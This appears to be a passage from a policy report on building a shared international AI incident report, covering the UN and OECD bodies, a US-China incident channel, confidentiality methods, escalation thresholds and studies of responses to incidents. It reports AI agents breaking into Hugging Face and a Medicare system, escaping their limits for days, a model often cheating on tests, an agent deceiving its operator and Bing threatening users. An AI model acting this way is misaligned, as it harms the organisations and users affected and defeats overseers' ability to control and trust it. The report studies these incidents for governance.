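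The country where most leading developers are based refused to endorse the main scientific summary of the risks of their products. The second edition was still published, but it might not have been if every government had needed to approve the text.

The arrangement also relies heavily on Britain. The British government commissioned the report, and its secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A future British government could withdraw its support, as the American government did.

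The UN's scientific panel has a broader membership, with 40 members from 37 countries. Its co-chair Maria Ressa explained in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that it included a finding only when there was broad scientific consensus. That rule is sensible for summarising research but poor for investigating incidents, because 40 people can't reach a consensus about logs that most of them haven't seen.

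Even this panel has trouble showing that it is independent. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note that the panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they attached. It also doesn't publish its members' financial interests, and outsiders can't tell whether governments may filter its findings. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of improper influence. They also observe that the panel warns about developers testing their own models, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its own claims about capabilities.

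The panel could easily fix the first two faults by publishing a page of interests and payments, and it is worth doing so early. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies wither when they lose the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy.

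The OECD has useful definitions and an incident monitor, but neither China nor India is a member. It also runs a scheme, set up under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, in which companies voluntarily describe how they manage AI risks. Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders didn't mention the process in their June 2026 texts, a month after an update to the scheme. Meanwhile, China is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the founding agreement.

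*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's site, is more hopeful. It argues that rival powers worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. It also finds growing agreement on prompt reporting of incidents. But it says California's law covers the theft of model weights, when the law covers such theft only if it leads to death or injury. Summaries can make laws look more alike than they are, and two governments that fear the same danger may still reject each other's account of a particular event.

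### The incident channel between the two governments

The United States and China have been discussing an emergency channel for AI since 2023. When their officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Later in 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

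On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed it the next day in almost the same words, but with "AI" instead of "SI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Progress since then has been slow. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent announced a separate agreement that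 humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He told CNBC the agreement wouldn't affect the two countries' competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first need its own system for making major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would likely meet it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

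Those two thresholds would produce very different channels. An agent that entered a Chinese company's server and read a few files would set off an alert under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

Even a successful channel wouldn't produce a public report. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information, so outsiders might never see the messages. It could still help a report's authors. The governments would have to define a serious incident in terms both could use, and the authors could borrow that definition. If both governments later publicly acknowledged an event, the authors could also be much more confident about the basic facts.

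### Keeping secrets in a public report

Some facts should stay out of a public report, at least for a while. A detailed account of how an agent entered a hospital's network could help a criminal do the same. The authors have three ways to deal with such information.

The writers can put sensitive details in a restricted annex. If an AI agent entered a network, for example, the public version would say that it did, which safeguard failed and how many records the agent reached, while the annex would explain how it got in. Regulators and security staff could read the annex after signing a confidentiality agreement. Public readers can't check conclusions that depend on the annex, so someone independent should read both versions and state whether the public one is fair. METR did something similar when it read a less redacted version of Anthropic's 2025 risk assessment.

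An annex would also make an international report harder to run. American and Chinese officials might not want each other to read about weaknesses in their own countries' models. Each national institute could hold the annex for its own country's companies and confirm particular facts to the report's authors.

They can also delay publication, which works well when a specific event will end the danger, such as the hospital fixing its network. But if a company objects only because it dislikes the news, the model may be off the market by the time the company agrees to publish. Every delayed item should therefore have a release date, and the public version should show that something is missing.

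The third method is aggregation, or publishing totals instead of individual cases. As with California's summary, this hides very little when only a few companies could be responsible, for example if an official report said, without naming the developer, that one of six had lost control of an agent for three days in March.

| What the reader knows | Developers left | Chance of guessing correctly |
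|---|---|---|
| Only the official statement | 6 | 17% |
| Two of them had no agents on the internet in March | 4 | 25% |
| An auditor published a check of a third one's logs and found nothing | 3 | 33% |
| The reader works for one of the remaining three and knows it wasn't responsible | 2 | 50% |

If a newspaper then reports that one of the two remaining developers cancelled a product launch on 30 March, most people will assume that developer was the one involved. They may be wrong, which would be unfair to a company that did nothing. If there were 800 companies, as there are in the railway industry, instead of six AI developers, clues that ruled out half of them would still leave 400.

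Totals by category have the same weakness. Statistics offices often withhold a figure if fewer than three companies contributed to it. Here is how that rule might work for the six developers over a year.

| Type of incident | Incidents | Developers involved | Published under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted an outsider without permission | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Entered an outside system | 5 | 2 | No |
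| Deceived its operator | 1 | 1 | No |

The rule removes the two categories that readers most need. If officials ignored it and published the total of five break-ins, either of the two developers could subtract its own count to find the other's.

It would be better for the report to name developers by default and describe only victims in general terms. An agent with internet access can reach thousands of organisations, so calling a victim "a hospital in Europe" gives it real protection, as long as the report leaves out the exact date and the number of beds.

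### One global report or several?

A single report would be easier to use. The UN panel warned in July that many countries can't evaluate the most advanced AI systems for themselves. A regulator with a staff of four couldn't determine which of three conflicting accounts is right. Developers would also answer one set of questions instead of several.

If everyone relied on a single report, they would all share its mistakes. If a government stopped that report, as American officials stopped CAISSI's publications, readers would have no alternative. A report that many governments jointly controlled would be harder to stop, but it might omit any statement that one of them disliked.

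Comparing several reports can also give an estimate of how many incidents they all missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose one team finds 40 AI incidents in a year, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all incidents, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. Together the teams found 46, so they probably missed about four.

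The method works only if the teams search independently. If both mostly read the same company announcements, their lists will overlap heavily even when dozens of incidents remain secret. If 29 incidents had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would have been about 41, the number the teams had found, and readers might have wrongly concluded that nothing was missing.

If there are several reports, a developer could also cite the one that attributes the fewest incidents to it, and a campaigner could cite the one that attributes the most. Report writers could limit this by using the same definitions and the same reference number for each event, and by publishing a yearly list of their disagreements.

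Two reports would be a reasonable start. A team outside government could write the first, with funding from several countries and confidential evidence from their national institutes. A non-profit could write the second from victims' accounts, court records and its own technical work. The first team would see more evidence, but the non-profit would have no confidential access to lose if it published something a developer disliked. If a Chinese institute later produced a third report that used the same numbers to identify incidents, officials in China and elsewhere could compare accounts of an incident without negotiating a joint text.

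## Would a common report lead to better decisions?

An accurate, independent and up-to-date report could still have no effect on decisions. Its value depends on whether regulators, insurers, judges and diplomats would decide differently after reading it, and on how sure they need to be before they act.

### How certain does each decision need to be?

A regulator can open an investigation on much weaker evidence than she would need to restrict a product, because a needless investigation costs far less than a needless restriction. Suppose she suspects an agent has a fault that would cause $50 million of damage. If a $500,000 investigation would let her prevent the damage, it is worth opening when the chance of a fault is above 1%. If she could prevent the damage only by restricting the agent, at a cost of $30 million to its users, the chance would have to be above 60%.

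The levels of certainty in this table are judgments based on the same reasoning.

| Decision | Finding that would matter most | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | A credible account of a breach that the developer hasn't explained | Low |
| Restricting a deployment | The same fault in the version people use, with its normal safeguards on | High, unless the harm would be irreversible |
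| Setting an insurance premium | Incidents per hour of use, and what each one costs | No fixed level |
| Judging in court what a developer could have foreseen | Warnings the developer could have read before it acted | High for the date of the warning, lower for whether it was right |
| Calling for an international response | Harm that is crossing borders or can't be undone | Low for a few extreme dangers, higher for the rest |

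The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an unreleased model with some safeguards switched off. That was ample reason to investigate OpenAI, but weak evidence for restricting the products its customers were using.

An insurer can use an uncertain estimate by charging a higher premium to cover the uncertainty. Suppose a report estimates between one and four breaches per million agent hours. If a client's agents work 500,000 hours a year and an average breach costs $200,000, the insurer expects to pay between $100,000 and $400,000 a year, and will probably set the premium near the top of that range. If the next report narrowed the rate to between one and two, the top of the range would fall to $200,000.

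In court, the date of a warning matters most. METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on tests. A quarterly report with a cut-off date of 30 June would have included this finding at the end of July, too late to warn OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A rival whose agents did the same thing in October would have a much weaker excuse, because the report would already have been published.

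*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also proposes letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors'. As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions the paper examined gave courts that power. A common report that recorded which safeguards each developer used would make the comparison easier.

### Choosing the trigger before the incident

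Setting a threshold before an incident makes officials harder to pressure afterwards, which is one advantage of the fixed thresholds for famine. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier AI has no stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast. Any threshold would therefore need regular review. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sensibly advises policymakers to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

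Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, developed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. In simplified form, officials would ask:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it was military?
3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
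4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, officials assess them together.
5. What kind of harm did it do, and was the harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other developers or countries share?

A yes to question 3 triggers an international response immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. The World Health Organization similarly requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox. Such a rule makes sense when there is little time to act, the likely harm is severe and irreversible, and nobody can see the whole chain of events. For example, a developer might see its model help someone plan an attack but have no way of knowing whether they carried it out.

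The researchers applied the criteria to ten cases. Five warranted an international response, including a spying campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude. Two warranted only an alert to other countries, and three warranted neither. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was among those three because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would fail, and the researchers acknowledge that other people might judge the same cases differently. For example, the Hugging Face attack required an immediate international response if "loss of control" means that agents escaped their limits for a few days. But the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term to mean that nobody has a clear way to regain control, and the attack didn't meet that condition. A common report could help by using one definition and stating how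 long the developer took to stop its agents.

### Why slow harms don't set off the alarm

Some harms have no obvious beginning and do little damage in any one case. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 500,000 people a week showed warning signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT. An official who read one of these conversations would probably see no reason to call another government.

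California's threshold for a catastrophic risk applies to a single incident, and the law doesn't require officials to add up smaller ones. EU rules for banks and other financial companies, by contrast, require them to group computer failures that have the same cause. Question 4 applies this idea to AI.

Grouping doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody still has to rate the severity of the group. Gomez and colleagues assessed two slow harms this way, the distress of chatbot users and the mass creation of fake sexual images with the Grok chatbot. They concluded that both needed an international response, which requires severity of at least level 4 out of 5. Yet neither scored above level 3 in any category of harm, because the scale describes psychological distress and loss of dignity poorly. The conclusion therefore depended on the researchers' judgment that the harms were more severe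 than their scores indicated.

Slow harms cross borders all the time, so a rule based on international spread would be triggered either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance, as banks do for fraud. Officials would measure the normal rate of harm and respond when the rate rose unusually fast or passed an agreed limit.

A quarterly report would suit this approach because it could publish the rate in every issue, but developers would first have to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts users with warning signs of particular conditions, while Anthropic looks for conversations that might seriously weaken a user's ability to think or act independently. Anthropic found such conversations in fewer than one in 1,000 of those it studied, although they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

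The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose officials respond only if the rate rises by more than 20% in a quarter, and it rises by 10% every quarter. They would never respond, even though the rate would more than triple in three years. They should also compare each quarter with a fixed starting point, and ask whether the starting level was acceptable.

Developers' logs would still miss some slow harms. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, mention state-run influence campaigns that left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists discovered the campaigns.

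### Should policy wait for evidence?

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, and argued that regulation must be based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should address only risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply.

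**A rule based on a mistaken belief can do harm.** Both sides largely accept this. Casper and colleagues agree that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone "substantive" regulation, which restricts what developers may do. They don't think it is a good reason to postpone "process" regulation, which governs how developers work, for example by making them register models or report incidents. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation.

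Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence we already have is not a fair guide to the risks, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. They give the example of Microsoft, which never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. The events of 2026 support their argument. Evidence of the Medicare breach was in OpenAI's logs for weeks before anyone there noticed it, so a policymaker who asked in July for proof that agents broke into government websites would not have seen all the evidence that already existed.

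Casper and colleagues' strongest point is that rules can produce the missing evidence. They list 15 kinds of process regulation that would help, including independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, so its veto also blocked a source of evidence. But California's later reporting law didn't cover the Hugging Face breach, so a badly designed process rule can leave policymakers almost as poorly informed as no rule.

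**Process rules have little downside.** Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models practically negligible. That is plausible for registration, but less so for a duty to document dangers, because companies fear lawsuits. The researchers reply that if the records lead to new rules or lawsuits, it will be because people found the evidence persuasive. That is a good answer for society as a whole, but it won't reassure companies.

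Casper and colleagues also warn that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to AI or other technology companies. The article should have disclosed these ties, but the omission doesn't show that its argument was wrong.

The two sides have since moved closer. *The California Report*, which Newsom requested and Bommasani helped to write, came out in June 2025. It counts predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. It also supports policies that generate evidence, including whistleblower protection and the reporting of harmful events. The main remaining disagreement is over how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model. A common report could inform that debate without settling it.

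### Would the next issue become an excuse?

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for stronger evidence may leave people unprotected. A standing report should ease this dilemma by shortening the wait, since new evidence would arrive every three months.

But a quarterly report could also make delay easier to justify. A minister who didn't want to act could repeatedly ask to wait for the next issue, since it would always be less than three months away and would allow a better-informed decision.

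Waiting for the next issue of the report is worthwhile only if it could change the decision and the expected savings exceed the cost of the delay. Suppose a regulator plans to restrict an AI agent that she expects to cause $2 million of damage a month, so waiting three months for the next issue would cost $6 million. A needless restriction would cost $20 million. If there is a 20% chance that the next issue will show the restriction is unnecessary, waiting saves $4 million on average, which is less than the cost of the delay, so she should act now. If the chance is 40%, waiting saves $8 million on average, so she should wait.

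Governments could make it harder to delay by publishing in advance, separately from the report, which findings would lead them to act. A regulator might announce that it will open an investigation if two developers report the same failure, and that it will decide by a fixed date even if the evidence is still unclear. The report would contain only facts, and anyone could check whether the regulator had done what it said.

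### Do recorded incidents lead to corrections?

Better information won't help much if nobody acts on it. In *What Comes After Harm*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined the aftermath of 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public database based mainly on news reports. They studied 200 cases closely to develop categories of response, then used a language model to classify the full set, allowing more than one response per incident. The model agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample.

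| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Fine, criminal charge or other penalty | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 11% |
| Change in law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent end to a product or feature | 4% |

About 28% of incidents led to at least one change in a product, law or policy, and 15% led to a penalty or compensation. The public statements included both denials and apologies.

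These figures depend heavily on definitions. While choosing cases to study, the same researchers found that 671 incidents, or 63%, had led to "substantial" action, which included investigations with consequences. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of 480 cases from the AI Incident Database. It identified these by keyword search, so an article that only quoted a demand for a recall might have counted. *When AI Fails, What Works* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) found responses in 71% of 9,705 news articles, but it counted articles instead of incidents and included denials as responses.

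Companies therefore often respond in some visible way, but they seem much less likely to compensate victims or abandon a product. They may also fix problems without telling anyone, which none of these studies could detect.

Incidents rarely change what companies tell investors, either. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 845 incidents involving a type of risk the company had already disclosed. The company left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of cases, and added a reference to the technology, product, feature or harm involved in only 2.7%.

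None of this shows that a common report would lead to more corrections. But if the report included follow-up on developers' promises, a buyer could ask about a fix that was still missing nine months later.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

An error in a common report can spread to everyone who relies on it, as the British government's reliance on the Danish report about Eritrea showed. Suppose five regulators research an event separately, and each has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 3,000. If they all rely on a common report with a 5% chance of error, each regulator is less likely to be wrong, but the chance that all five are wrong rises to 1 in 20. They may also take longer to notice the error, because none of them will have reached a different conclusion.

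The best reply is that regulators' research is rarely independent now. If five regulators read the same company announcement, they already share its errors and may not realise it. A common report would at least show them which claims rest on that announcement, and one correction could reach all five.

That reply is persuasive for routine decisions. For a decision that would be hard to reverse, such as forcing a company to withdraw a product, the regulator should still check the crucial finding herself. She will have time to do so if she can rely on the report for everything else.

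### When silence looks like safety

Readers may also assume that if a report mentions no problem, there isn't one. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. Those flights helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. But even a shuttle with a 1 in 10 chance of exploding on each flight would survive nine flights about 39% of the time.

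Listing known gaps would help, but readers also need to know how thoroughly the authors searched. Suppose the authors read 5,000 randomly chosen agent runs and found no breaches. If they would have spotted any breach, they could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 6 in 10,000. A hospital running 100,000 agent tasks a year could then see that the result still allowed for up to about 60 breaches a year, which it couldn't work out from "no breaches found" alone.

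Missing information doesn't prove failure either. Mumtaz and colleagues report that companies had no response plan in 92.7% of the incidents they studied, but they relied on the database's news reports and other public details. The researchers would have counted a company as having no plan if those sources didn't mention one.

They also found that companies complied with EU monitoring rules far more often when they had discovered the incident themselves (87.5% of cases) than when they had not (5.3%). However, their test for compliance partly depended on how the incident was discovered, so the method produced some of that difference. A common report should mark such cases "unknown" and name the company that could supply the answer, so that a regulator knows whom to ask.
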